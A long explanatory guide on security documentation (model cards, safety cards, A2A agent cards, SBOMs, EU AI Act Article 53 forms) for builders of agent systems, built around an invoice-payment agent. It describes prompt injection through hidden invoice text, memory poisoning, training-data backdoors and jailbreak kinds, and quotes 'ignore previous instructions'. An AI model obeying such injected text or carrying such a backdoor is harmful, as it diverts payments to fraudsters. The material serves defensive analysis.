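# Model cards, agent cards and other security documentation for builders of AI agent systems

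## Who supplies the parts of an agent system, and which documents come with them

An agent system is a language model connected to tools, memory and instructions so that it can take actions over several steps, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database and sending a reply. The organisation that offers one has seldom made all of it. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance shared by several national cyber security agencies, lists data, models, software, infrastructure and third-party services among the things organisations often source or manage. An upstream developer supplies a model, tool or agent for others to build with. A downstream provider, a term with a legal definition in the EU's AI Act, builds those parts into an agent system and offers or operates it. Upstream developers publish or hand over documents about their parts, including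 model cards, tool schemas and agent cards. Most of these documents were first created for purposes other than security, but a downstream provider that wants to know how its agent could go wrong has to start from them.

### How the parts fit together

Suppose a firm wants to automate some of the work of its accounts department. Its agent reads suppliers' emails, checks invoices against orders and proposes payments for a member of staff to approve. The firm takes four parts from outside:

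- a hosted frontier model, that is, one of the most capable general models, which runs on its developer's servers and which the firm reaches over the internet;
- a document classifier, a small open-weight model (anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produced) which somebody has fine-tuned, or trained further, to tell invoices from delivery notes and advertising;
- an accounting tool from a third-party publisher, connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agent systems discover and call tools;
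- an agent that belongs to a partner, a logistics company, and confirms whether goods have arrived.

The firm writes the instructions and decides what the agent keeps in memory. It also builds the harness, which is the software that surrounds the model, runs the tools and manages memory.

When an email arrives with a PDF attached, the classifier labels the PDF an invoice. The harness combines the firm's instructions, the text of the email and invoice, and the descriptions of the available tools into one long input and sends it to the hosted model. The model returns a request to call the accounting tool with an order number. The harness makes the call and appends the tool's reply to the input. In the next round, the model may request a query to the logistics company's agent. After a few rounds, the model produces a payment proposal, and the harness stores a note about the supplier for next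 time.

In the workshop report *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) define an agent in this compositional way, as a compound system with one or more language models and, typically, some autonomy, memory and tools. An analyst can then examine each element and connection, and reuse existing security models for the elements that are ordinary software. They acknowledge that, with this approach, it is difficult to decide where the agent stops and its environment begins. The logistics company's agent is an example. The firm did not build it and cannot change it, yet a false delivery confirmation from it can lead to a real payment.

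### Who controls what

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) divides responsibility for agent security among five groups. Model developers can anticipate how others will deploy their models, assess general risks and keep working on defences against manipulated input. Deployers, who serve the agent to users, have more concrete controls. They can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the access it needs, validate its inputs and outputs, watch for anomalies and keep logs. Tool and harness providers supply parts of the system. Third parties, such as merchants, run the sites and services that the agent deals with. Users decide how much access to grant the agent, and greater access increases the damage it could do.

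The Forum is an industry body of frontier model developers, and it makes sense to read its division of duties with that in mind. Its list for deployers is long and specific, while its list for model developers consists mostly of anticipating, assessing and "ongoing work". It defines tool and harness providers but gives them no duties. The downstream provider has no separate entry. In one passage the Forum counts whoever builds the agent as a developer, but in another it uses that word only for those responsible for the underlying models.

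Part of the imbalance has a technical reason. Defences inside a model are probabilistic and sometimes fail, whereas limits on files, credentials and network access hold regardless of what the model produces. Only the deployer, the party that runs the agent, can set those limits. The Frontier Model Forum describes an attack that does little in a tightly restricted agent but leaks data from one with broad access. Still, the deployer needs to understand the agent to choose sensible limits.

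In the example, the firm is both the downstream provider and the deployer. If it sold the agent to other companies, they would be the deployers and would depend on the firm's documents much as the firm depends on its suppliers' documents.

### Why the firm cannot simply look

The firm can send the hosted model any input and read the output, but it cannot inspect the weights or training data, and it may not notice when the developer changes the model. Yet if a payment goes to a fraudster, the unpaid supplier will complain to the firm, whichever part of the system failed.

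Downloading the classifier gives the firm its weights, but nobody can tell by reading millions of numbers how the model will treat a particular invoice. The training data often stay with whoever trained the model. The firm can test the classifier, but only on the inputs it thinks to try.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that a particular trigger sets off. An attacker who can add examples to the classifier's fine-tuning data might pair an odd phrase in an invoice's footer with the label "already checked". The classifier learns this pairing along with the genuine examples. It still works normally on invoices without the phrase, so it passes the firm's tests, and the attacker can use the phrase months later. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC (2025), lists hidden backdoors, poisoned data and malicious code as supply chain threats. If the firm knows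 who trained the model and on what data, it knows who had the opportunity to plant a backdoor, though this does not rule one out.

Prompt injection is text planted in an email, web page, file or tool reply that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker needs no access to training. The attack works because the harness feeds the model the firm's instructions and a stranger's email as a single stream of text. The Frontier Model Forum traces the problem to this missing separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. For example, a fraudster could write in white text on a white invoice that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance director has approved the new account. A person would see an ordinary invoice, but the model would also receive the hidden text and might act on it.

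An attack can reach the model most obviously through the email, but also through any other part that returns text to it. A compromised accounting tool could put instructions in its replies as well as run malicious code. The logistics company's agent could pass on an injection from something it had read. If the harness saves the false bank details in memory, the agent can keep using them long after someone has deleted the email, which is known as memory poisoning.

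### The documents and where they came from

The oldest AI-specific format, the datasheet, describes a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet on its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's datasheet records its purpose, contents, collection process and recommended uses. The format was not designed mainly for security, but *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds that it already covers some of what a security reader wants and needs only a few more questions.

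A model card is a structured document that describes one model's intended use, training, evaluation results and limitations. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed it as a record of one or two pages. The paper focused on fairness and called for test results broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type. Its two worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. None of the nine sections in the proposed card is about attackers.

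Meta proposed system cards in 2022, arguing that a card on one model gives an incomplete picture when a product combines several models with other technology. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, describes a system card as showing, step by step, how a system handles an actual input. The term now mostly means a developer's longer report on a released model or product, covering its safety tests and safeguards. These reports describe the developer's system, so they don't cover the firm's payment agent.

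These formats leave the level of detail largely to whoever fills them in. NTIA compared two of Meta's model cards. The card for the first LLaMA model listed the sources of its training data and the percentage from each, while the LLaMA 2 card mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. A reader cannot tell from such an omission whether the developer didn't know the details or didn't want to disclose them.

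A tool schema is the machine-readable definition of a tool. Under the specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, the definition has a unique name, a description in ordinary language, an input schema and, optionally, an output schema. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model itself uses these fields to select a tool. The schema is therefore documentation for the firm as well as input to the model, and a misleading description can misdirect both.

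"Agent card" has two meanings, which are easily confused. In the broad sense, it is a document for people that describes a whole agent, including its model, tools, permissions, autonomy and tests. Practitioners who took part in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted a similar document that would include the agent's owner, its developer, the tools it uses, its level of autonomy and evidence that it has no more access than it needs. In practice, these cards have no single fixed form.

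The A2A Agent Card is much narrower. It is a file in the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025, and an agent's server publishes it so that other agents can find and use that agent. The Agentic AI Foundation sums up its contents as who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The calling system fetches the file and passes its free-text fields to a model, which uses them to decide whether to delegate the task. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports that version 1.0 has 14 fields and requires 8 of them; the fields for login methods and a digital signature are optional. A valid signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the agent does what the card claims. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected only 310 cards,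 so the firm's partner may well not have published one.

Bills of materials come from ordinary software security. Each is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software, which an organisation can search when someone finds a flaw in one of them. The US published minimum contents in 2021. CISA, the US cyber security agency, and agencies from several other countries replaced them in July 2026 with the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* confirms that the new version applies to AI software too. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) added voluntary elements for the parts that ordinary software lacks, covering models, datasets and the flow of data through a system. Nichols and colleagues had already proposed a bill of materials for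 agents that extends both model cards and the software inventory.

Some of the information that security readers most want, such as training-data summaries, model lineage and robustness results, may appear in a model card, a system card, a separate file or nowhere. A training-data summary is a published account of the kinds and sources of data that a developer used to train a model. Model lineage records which models and model outputs a model derives from, and by which steps. Robustness results report how well a model or agent withstood attacks, often as an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieved their goal.

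### What the firm needs to know about each part

| Part | Who controls it | What the firm can examine | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier model | Model developer | Inputs and outputs | Intended and excluded uses; resistance to prompt injection, and against which attacks; which safeguards come with the rented model; notice of version changes; what happens to the firm's data |
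| Document classifier | Developer of the original model and whoever fine-tuned it; after download, the firm | The weights file; behaviour on test documents | The original model and each later training step; sources of the fine-tuning data, and who could alter them; a way to check that the file is genuine; document types and languages on which it does badly |
| Accounting tool | Tool publisher | The schema; the code, if the publisher releases it | What each function reads and changes; where it sends data; the permissions it requires; whether the publisher can change the tool or its description without notice |
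| Logistics company's agent | Logistics company | Its replies; its A2A Agent Card, if there is one | Who answers for it; the model and tools behind it; what untrusted text it reads; whether it passes work to further agents; what it keeps of the firm's order data |

The entries for the accounting tool follow the Frontier Model Forum's rule that a tool's risk depends on what data it can reach, what it can modify and whether it can communicate outside set boundaries. A tool that only looks up orders poses a very different risk from one that can also edit a supplier's bank details, even if the publisher sells both under one name. The firm also needs a version number in every entry, because a test result or a known flaw applies to a particular version. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading the maturity of agents, includes pinning dependencies and third-party tools to fixed versions among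 its criteria. The firm can pin the classifier, but whether it can pin the hosted model and the partner's agent depends on what their suppliers offer.

I would expect the partner's agent to be the hardest row to fill.

 

*AgentStripes* sets a modest standard for documenting such an agent. A newcomer should be able to learn from the documentation what the agent does, for whom, what it takes in and produces, and its limitations or forbidden uses. *AgentStripes* also expects defined limits on any work one agent hands to another. A logistics company may have written none of this down, particularly if it built the agent for its own staff and opened it to partners later. In that case, the firm can ask for the information or treat every reply from the agent as it would an email from a stranger.

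The suppliers' documents don't cover a risk that the firm needs to know about, which comes from combining the parts. The Frontier Model Forum passes on a practitioners' rule of thumb called the "lethal trifecta". It holds that the danger of an attacker reaching private data rises sharply when one agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The payment agent meets all three conditions because it has access to the accounts, reads suppliers' emails and has a channel to the logistics company. The accounting tool's publisher knows about the accounts and the logistics company knows about the channel, but neither necessarily knows about the emails, so only the firm can describe the full combination.

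## Model cards: intended use, limitations and security fields

The payment firm found its document classifier on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. The model card is the page the firm sees before downloading the model. A security reader can learn a good deal from the card's nine sections, although Mitchell and colleagues did not design it with attackers in mind.

### The nine sections, read for security

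The *Model details* section lists the developer, date, version, type of model, licence and contact address. Mitchell and colleagues included the version partly so that readers could match known bugs to the right release. A firm using the model would report flaws to the contact address. Developers may leave out private information and proprietary training techniques.

*Intended use* lists the uses and users that the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope, which the developer is least likely to have tested. The section is based on the warning labels on food and toys. One sample entry in the section rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The firm could apply that limit by having its harness send shorter documents to a person.

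Four sections describe the testing. *Factors* are conditions that may change performance, such as the camera that took a picture or, for invoices, the scanner and the language. The developer should list both the factors that matter and those it tested, and explain any difference. *Metrics* include the decision threshold, the score above which the classifier labels a document an invoice. *Evaluation data* should contain typical cases and difficult ones, meaning unusual cases rather than ones designed to deceive the model. *Quantitative analyses* give the results for each factor.

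A reader worried about backdoors would look first at the *Training data* section, but it has the weakest requirement. If the data are proprietary, basic details are enough.

Model cards address security only under *ethical considerations*, and even there it is not the focus, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*. The prompts for this section cover sensitive data, effects on human life, mitigations, risks and harms, and especially fraught uses. Under risks and harms, the developer should try to identify who might be harmed, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and what remains unknown. A developer could answer every prompt by discussing biased outputs, without considering deliberate attacks on the model. The ninth section, *caveats and recommendations*, is for anything the other sections don't cover.

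### A tenth section

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, which appeared in July 2025, proposes a tenth section with five fields:

- **Risk analysis:** how sensitive the data are, how widely people will use the model, who has access and at what level, and what an attacker could gain.
- **Training and evaluation data:** where the data came from, and whether the developer removed suspicious examples or trained the model on sample attacks.
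- **Model security:** protective changes to the model itself, such as pruning away parts of the network, and any watermark that helps to authenticate it.
- **Stealing and inference attacks:** limits on queries, monitoring of users and login controls, which make it harder to copy a model or extract facts about its training data by questioning it.
- **Security testing:** whether anyone has tried to break the model, and what they found.

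It also adds four questions to the datasheet for datasets: whether the dataset's purpose makes it a likely target, whether its creators took steps against attacks when they processed it, whether there is a list of past attacks and malicious accesses, and whether it will receive security updates. For the classifier, the list of past attacks may be more useful than any of the model fields, because a tampered dataset can put a backdoor into every model trained on it.

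The proposal is based on a literature review and leaves the obvious experiment, attacking systems with and without the new documentation, to future work. Its fields suit a classifier better than a language model inside an agent, because the attacks it reviews include poisoning, backdoors and model theft but not prompt injection. Some fields also call for answers from the developer when the firm using the model is better placed to give them. The developer cannot enforce a query limit once the firm has downloaded the weights, and cannot know that a buyer will use the classifier to approve payments, so the firm has to do most of the risk analysis itself.

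### What developers write in practice

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, ICML 2026) audited the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card, 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields, and only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses that the developer forbids. The audit did not count Alibaba's published usage policy, because neither the cards nor the licences of its Qwen models refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would have nearly doubled the share of models with an acceptable use policy. Excluding it seems right for this purpose, because a builder who reads the card would never learn of the policy.

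To measure safety content, Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords in twelve risk categories from a generative AI risk profile by the US standards institute NIST. A model counts towards a category if its documentation contains at least one of the category's keywords. Information security had the most models, with 288, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with 256.

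Those two results are less reassuring than they look. The word "capabilities" alone makes a card count under information security, and it also matches a search term in the weapons category. A card that advertises a model's "impressive coding capabilities" therefore counts in both, even if it never mentions risk. The security list also includes "availability" and "integrity", but it omits "jailbreak", "prompt injection", "backdoor", "poisoning" and "adversarial", so it can miss the passages a security reader wants. The 75.2% appears to rest on the same search, and if so, it measures only the share of cards that use certain words.

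The audit also found almost no linear relationship between the number of keywords in a model's card and the model's downloads. R² was below 0.01, meaning that a fitted line explained less than 1% of the variation. The developer's identity was a better guide to how much a card contained, with Meta and Google using more of the keywords and Qwen fewer. The sample included only popular models, so the result does not show how their cards compare with those of obscure ones.

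The classifier may well be one of the obscure ones. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) covers all 461,181 model cards that were on Hugging Face in July 2024, and found a risk-related section in 64,116 of them, or 14%. Of those sections, 96% were exact duplicates and some 85% had no substance, mostly because the developer had left the template's request for risk information in place. That leaves 9,668 cards with risk content, about 2% of the total. The content leaned towards technical faults and bias, with little on fraud and manipulation, which are common in records of real incidents and are the payment firm's main worry.

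Studies using other methods support the same conclusion. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 cards on the depth of their content. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while only about 20% covered interpretability, or how far the model's outputs can be explained. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined machine-readable fields for about 98,000 models and found the technical limitations field filled in for 16.74% of them and the safety risk assessment field for 9.76%. Developers who helped design *RiskRAG* (2025), a tool that suggests risks and mitigations for a given model, explained that they concentrate on the technical parts of a card and often overlook the risk section.

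### The safety card template

Chae and colleagues identify two faults in current model cards. Safety warnings don't cite tests that a reader could repeat, and developers rarely disclose which other models influenced their own. The paper's appendix contains a template for a separate "safety card" meant to correct both faults.

| Section of the template | What the developer fills in |
|---|---|
| 0. Scope and purpose | A statement that the card is a disclosure and not a guarantee, with what it covers and leaves out |
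| 1. Identity and deployment | Name and version; type (base, instruction-tuned, chat or agentic); access to tools; size and training compute; intended and discouraged uses; assumptions, such as that users will fine-tune the model |
| 2. Heritage | Base model and exact checkpoint; further pretraining or merging; other models that supplied training examples or feedback, and their share; filtering of synthetic data; data sources and copyright |
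| 3. Alignment and safety training | Each training stage and whether people or a model gave the feedback; how much of a model's feedback people checked; who attacked the model in tests, how, and what changed as a result |
| 4. Observed safety behaviour | Which tests the developer ran after each change; responses to direct, reworded, role-play and multi-turn harmful requests; medical, legal, financial, self-harm and child-safety content; jailbreaks and prompt injection; bias; the effort needed to remove safeguards |
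| 5. Benchmarks (optional) | Scores, comparisons, who or what judged them, date, and whether others can reproduce them |
| 6. Limitations and gaps | Specific failure modes; what the developer did not test; known unknowns |
| 7. Notice for derivatives | A warning that the findings apply to this checkpoint only; advice to re-test after any fine-tuning |
| 8. Related documents | Use policy, licence, technical report and data card, and whether they agree; card version and review date; a safety contact and a process for reporting flaws |

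The template puts provenance above benchmark scores. Chae and colleagues argue that nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which upstream systems influenced its training. They also let makers of derived models refer to the base model's card but not copy it word for word, which would rule out much of the duplication that Rao and colleagues found.

Agent builders should read section 6 first because it has a checkbox for "Tool-augmented or agentic use not evaluated". If the developer has ticked it, the rest of the card describes the model in conversation, and builders will need their own tests of the model in an agent.

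Section 4 lists jailbreaks and injections that a person can type to the model, including "ignore previous instructions", role-play, gradual escalation, encoded text and translation. It doesn't cover instructions hidden in a document or a tool's reply. This gap matters for agents because the fraudster with the white text on a white invoice would reach the payment agent that way. Many of the items are also plain tick boxes. The developer can add the test set, the success rate and the most effective kind of bypass, but without these details, a ticked "resists role-play jailbreaks" is hardly more informative than the disclaimers it replaces.

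The template is for open-weight models, and Chae and colleagues exclude hosted ones, whose providers can enforce their policies by technical means. The firm would instead read the developer's system card for the hosted frontier model. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) note that Anthropic's system cards have covered prompt injection and the risks of letting a model operate a computer, and that OpenAI's have included tests by outside evaluators. They also warn that the lack of a common structure will confuse adopters trying to compare products.

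### Objections to fuller cards

Compulsory disclosures such as nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform anyone. They also burden the people who write them, crowd out more useful information and favour large companies. Chae and colleagues respond that these findings concern consumers, whereas readers of model cards are technically capable, and that poor voluntary disclosure may lead to heavier regulation. They accept that a template should not overwhelm readers with too many items.

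This reply addresses the reader's side of the problem but largely passes over the writer's. A large laboratory has the staff to run the tests in section 4, but someone who fine-tuned an invoice classifier in their spare time does not. Automation helps only partly. In *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten language models wrote cards from research papers. On average, they filled more than 70% of the expected fields in explicit categories such as model details, but less than half in abstract ones such as ethical considerations, where the papers offered little information. Zhang and colleagues advise treating such cards as drafts for human review. A generator also cannot report the results of tests that nobody ran. A fair minimum for a small developer would be to list the base model, the source of the fine-tuning data and what was not tested, all of which the developer already knows.

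Self-reporting bias is harder to answer, because developers gain from a favourable card and choose what goes into it. Chae and colleagues reply that selective disclosure becomes harder to sustain if the card, the use policy and the licence have to agree, and they recommend outside audits and checks by the hosting platforms. The consistency argument is weak, since one developer writes or chooses all three documents and can make them consistently flattering. The recommendation for outside checks is sound but not new. Mitchell and colleagues conceded in 2018 that a card's value depends on its creator's integrity, and they also pointed to third-party audits and adversarial testing.

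Safetywashing means publishing information or meeting formal metrics that make a system look safe without making it safer. Chae and colleagues say that their template reduces this danger because it calls for substantive information, which is true of some fields. Anyone with the weights can check a stated failure rate on a named test set, so a developer who reports a false one risks being caught. Readers can't check the tick boxes this way, nor can they check claims about hosted models when the developer keeps the tests private.

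### Writing a limitation that a builder can use

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at Red Hat call known limitations and biases perhaps the most actionable part of a system card, because an organisation can choose controls to compensate for them. That holds only if the entry is specific. Chae and colleagues quote "may generate harmful content" as typical of what developers write. This is true of practically every language model, and it doesn't specify the kind of content, a test, the conditions or a failure rate. It therefore gives a builder no reason to change anything or to prefer one model over another.

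*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) partly addressed this problem by pairing each risk with a sample prompt, a real output and details of the model that produced it. The entry below adds what a builder needs to make a decision. The model and numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tested condition | 400 requests, in English, for a phishing email that imitates a supplier. Testers made each request once in a single message and once spread over five messages, with the goal presented as staff training. Default settings, no external filter, no tools. Two people judged each output. |
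| Observed failure | The model wrote a usable phishing email for 12 of the 400 single-message requests (3%) and 124 of the 400 five-message requests (31%). |
| Affected versions | 1.2 and 1.3. The developer did not test 1.1 or any fine-tuned version. |
| Suggested mitigation | Run a content filter over the whole conversation. In a repeat of the five-message test this cut failures to 24 of 400 (6%), and it wrongly blocked 2% of ordinary business emails. A filter on the latest message alone made little difference. |
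| Not tested | Other languages; instructions that arrive inside documents or tool replies. |

Each row supports a decision. The gap between 3% and 31% shows that the danger lies in long conversations, and the builder can use the mitigation row to rule out a cheaper filter it might otherwise have installed. The 2% figure helps the builder judge whether the mitigation blocks too many emails. The version row shows when the entry stops applying and notes that the figures may no longer hold for a fine-tuned model. The payment firm can see from the last row that the developer has not examined hostile invoices, which are the firm's main exposure.

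A usable limitation can also be shorter. "Not for texts shorter than 100 tokens" takes one line, and a programmer can enforce it. The short entry and the long one both state a condition that builders can recognise in their own systems. The CLeAR principles, published by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, similarly require documentation to be actionable, as well as comparable, legible and robust (kept up to date).

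Entries are easier to keep up to date if each flaw has an identifier. Ordinary software has CVE numbers, public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, so suppliers writing notices and customers keeping inventories can refer to the same vulnerability. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a similar identifier for safety hazards in AI systems, and a record of which hazards people have reported and which the developer has fixed. If the phishing entry had such an identifier, the firm could ask whether version 1.4 fixes that hazard.

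### What to publish and what to hold back

Fraudsters can also learn from the phishing entry to spread a request over several messages. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* acknowledges this risk in its own proposal, since security details on a public card could help attackers design their attacks, particularly on open models.

How much an entry helps attackers and builders depends on its level of detail. Disclosing that a model is vulnerable to requests split over several messages helps builders more. The trick is well known and attackers would soon try it anyway, but a builder who has not heard of the weakness may install the wrong filter and never find out. Attackers could use the 400 prompts themselves at once, while the builder does not need them to choose a filter, though it would want them later to test it.

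This is a reason to disclose information in tiers. The public card gives the kind of weakness, the failure rate, the affected versions and the mitigation. Customers who have signed an agreement can get the test prompts and full results. The developer shares working attacks on an unfixed flaw only with the people who found it and perhaps a few trusted testers, then publishes a description once a fix is out. This last tier follows long-standing practice in software security, and the template of Chae and colleagues supports it with fields for a safety contact and a reporting process, which outside researchers can use to report flaws. The EU's Model Documentation Form also sorts information by reader, marking which items go to downstream providers and which to authorities.

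Tiers work better for hosted models than for open ones. The developer of a hosted model can repair it for every customer on the same day and then publish. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so old copies stay vulnerable and the entry has to remain on the card. Attackers can also download the weights and search them for weaknesses in private, with no query limit, so secrecy protects an open model less. Secrecy may also keep the information from people who need it. The payment firm can ask the developer of its hosted model for the restricted results because the two have a contract. It has no contract with whoever uploaded the classifier, so it may only ever get the public card for that model.

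A developer that withholds information should say so on the card. An entry such as "Tested for hidden instructions in documents; results on request" reveals almost nothing to an attacker, and the firm reading the card doesn't have to guess whether a blank field means a withheld result or no test.

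## What the law requires upstream developers to hand over

Developers write most model cards voluntarily, so the payment firm cannot insist on a complete one. However, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for many products, to supply documentation to companies that build on those models. If the firm operates its agent in the EU, it can demand this documentation for the hosted frontier model. The Act entitles it to much less information about the classifier, the accounting tool and the logistics company's agent. Even for the hosted model, the documentation's mandatory contents do not include test results or known weaknesses.

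### Article 53 and Annex XII

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties for model providers. Under point (a), the provider must keep a technical file on how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. It must give this file on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under point (b), the one that concerns builders, the provider must write documentation for companies that intend to integrate the model into their AI systems, and keep it up to date. Points (c) and (d) require a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

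The word "intend" lets the payment firm ask for the documentation before it commits to a model.

Point (b) sets both a purpose and a minimum. The documentation has to give builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. It must also contain at least the elements in the European Commission's *Annex XII*:

- the model's intended tasks, the kinds of AI system it can go into, and the acceptable use policies;
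- the release date, methods of distribution and licence;
- the architecture and the number of parameters, or weights;
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, the relevant software versions, and the technical means needed to integrate it;
- where applicable, the type and provenance of the data for training, testing and validation, and how the provider curated them.

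The minimum list serves the documentation's purpose poorly, because apart from the maximum input size, hardly any of the listed items describe a model's limitations. A provider could supply every item without disclosing that its model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in an invoice. The firm could argue that such a provider has not met its duty, because the list is expressly a minimum. The provider could reply that the Act doesn't specify what else the documentation must include, and that the sentence setting the minimum also protects trade secrets.

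### The Model Documentation Form as a builder receives it

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) provides a Model Documentation Form for meeting these duties. Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, although adherence is not conclusive evidence. Signatories may fill in the form or record the same information in another way.

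Crosses beside each row of the Form show whether the entry is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Signatories should give downstream providers the entries marked for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests them, states a legal basis and purpose, and asks only for what is strictly necessary. The table gives the main rows.

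| Row | What the developer enters | Do downstream providers receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Unique identifier and the public versions that the document covers | Yes |
| Model authenticity | Evidence of origin, such as a secure hash (a fingerprint of the file) or the web address of the service | No |
| Model dependencies | Any general-purpose models already on the market that the developer modified or fine-tuned to make this one | Yes |
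| Model architecture | General description in about 20 words | Yes |
| Total model size | Number of parameters | Only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion |
| Input modalities | Text, images, audio or video, with maximum sizes | Yes |
| Licence | Link to the licence; its type or category | Only the type or category |
| Acceptable use policy | A link or copy, or a statement that none exists | Yes |
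| Intended uses | Either the intended uses or the restricted and prohibited ones | Yes |
| Suitable AI systems | Either the types of system the model can go into or those it should not | Yes |
| Means of integration, hardware and software | What a builder needs to run and connect the model | Yes, and the authorities do not |
| Training process | Main stages, techniques and design choices, and the reasons for them | No |
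| Data type | Text, images, audio, video or other | Yes |
| Data provenance | Tick boxes for broad kinds of source | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | Methods of collection and annotation; models that generated synthetic data | No |
| Scope of the data | Domains, regions and languages | No |
| Data curation | Cleaning, filtering and other processing, in about 300 words | Yes |
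| Checks for unsuitable sources and for bias | Methods used during collection or processing | No |
| Amount of data, computation and energy | Figures and how the developer measured them | No |

The Form has no row for evaluation results, robustness or known limitations, even among the rows meant for the authorities. The Code's separate chapter on safety and security requires further documentation from providers of the most advanced models, but that documentation is also for the authorities.

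The closest substitutes are the rows on intended uses and suitable systems. In both, the developer can choose between positive and negative entries, so one that lists "data analysis" and "decision support systems" doesn't have to say what the model does badly. The payment firm would learn far more if the developer wrote that the model should not go into autonomous systems. The firm should check which kind of entry the developer chose, because a list of suitable systems doesn't imply that the developer tested the model in each of them.

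The provenance row has boxes for web crawling, public datasets, private third-party datasets, user data, data collected by other means, and the provider's own unpublished synthetic data. A large developer might tick them all. A tick for web crawling confirms to someone worried about backdoors that strangers could have placed text in the training data, which is true of many models. The curation row can be more useful if the developer describes how it looked for tampered data. However, the Form's examples of curation are removing advertisements, splitting text into tokens and translating passages back and forth to create variations, so a developer could complete the row without considering an attacker.

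The dependencies row covers models that the developer modified or fine-tuned, but not a model used only to generate some of the training examples. The developer reports that model in the row on obtaining data, which only the authorities can see.

Secrecy does not easily explain two of the omissions. A hash lets someone check a file without disclosing anything useful about how the developer made it, yet the Form does not give builders the authenticity row. Builders using a hosted model lose little from this, since they already know its web address. The Form also gives builders only a size range, although Annex XII lists the number of parameters. The exact number matters less for security than the missing test results.

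### Requests for further information

The firm can also seek those results under Measure 1.2 of the Code. Signatories publish contact details for builders, as Google does in its *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*. Builders can ask for information beyond the Form if they need it to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to their integration and to comply with the Act. The signatory must provide it within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after the request unless circumstances are exceptional. It may still protect its trade secrets.

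The payment firm would do well to ask questions specific to its own agent. A developer can answer "Is the model secure?" with a link to its marketing page. It is harder to evade "In your tests of the current version with tools enabled, how often did instructions hidden in a PDF attachment succeed?" That question is about a specific limitation, and the answer reveals little about how the developer trained the model. The firm may still meet resistance, because the measure mentions both understanding the model and complying with the Act. An agent that proposes invoice payments probably has few compliance duties of its own, so a provider could argue that the firm needs nothing more.

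The 14-day limit also applies only to signatories. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that did not sign the transparency chapter must still give builders the documentation that Article 53 requires, unless an exemption applies, but they have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

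Signatories update the documentation when relevant details change and keep the previous versions until ten years after the model went on the market. The period doesn't restart with each update, so a version replaced in the ninth year may be kept for only one more. The Code doesn't guarantee builders access to the old versions, because Measure 1.2 covers only the most recent one. If a fraudulent payment leads to a dispute in 2029, the firm may need to prove what the documentation stated when it chose the model in 2026, so it should save a dated copy of everything it receives.

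When the firm accepts the documents, it must also respect trade secrets and confidential business information, and protect the documents with adequate cybersecurity. If it sold its agent to other companies, it would need to ask which of the developer's entries it could copy into its own documentation.

### Open and fine-tuned models

Article 53 exempts open-source models from the duties in points (a) and (b) if the licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the weights and information on architecture and usage are public. A developer that publishes weights under a heavily restrictive licence may not qualify. Developers that qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced general-purpose models, so their developers must document them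 for builders even if anyone can download the weights. The Act does not require this documentation for exempt models, and builders who use those models are also the least likely to have a contract that could supply it.

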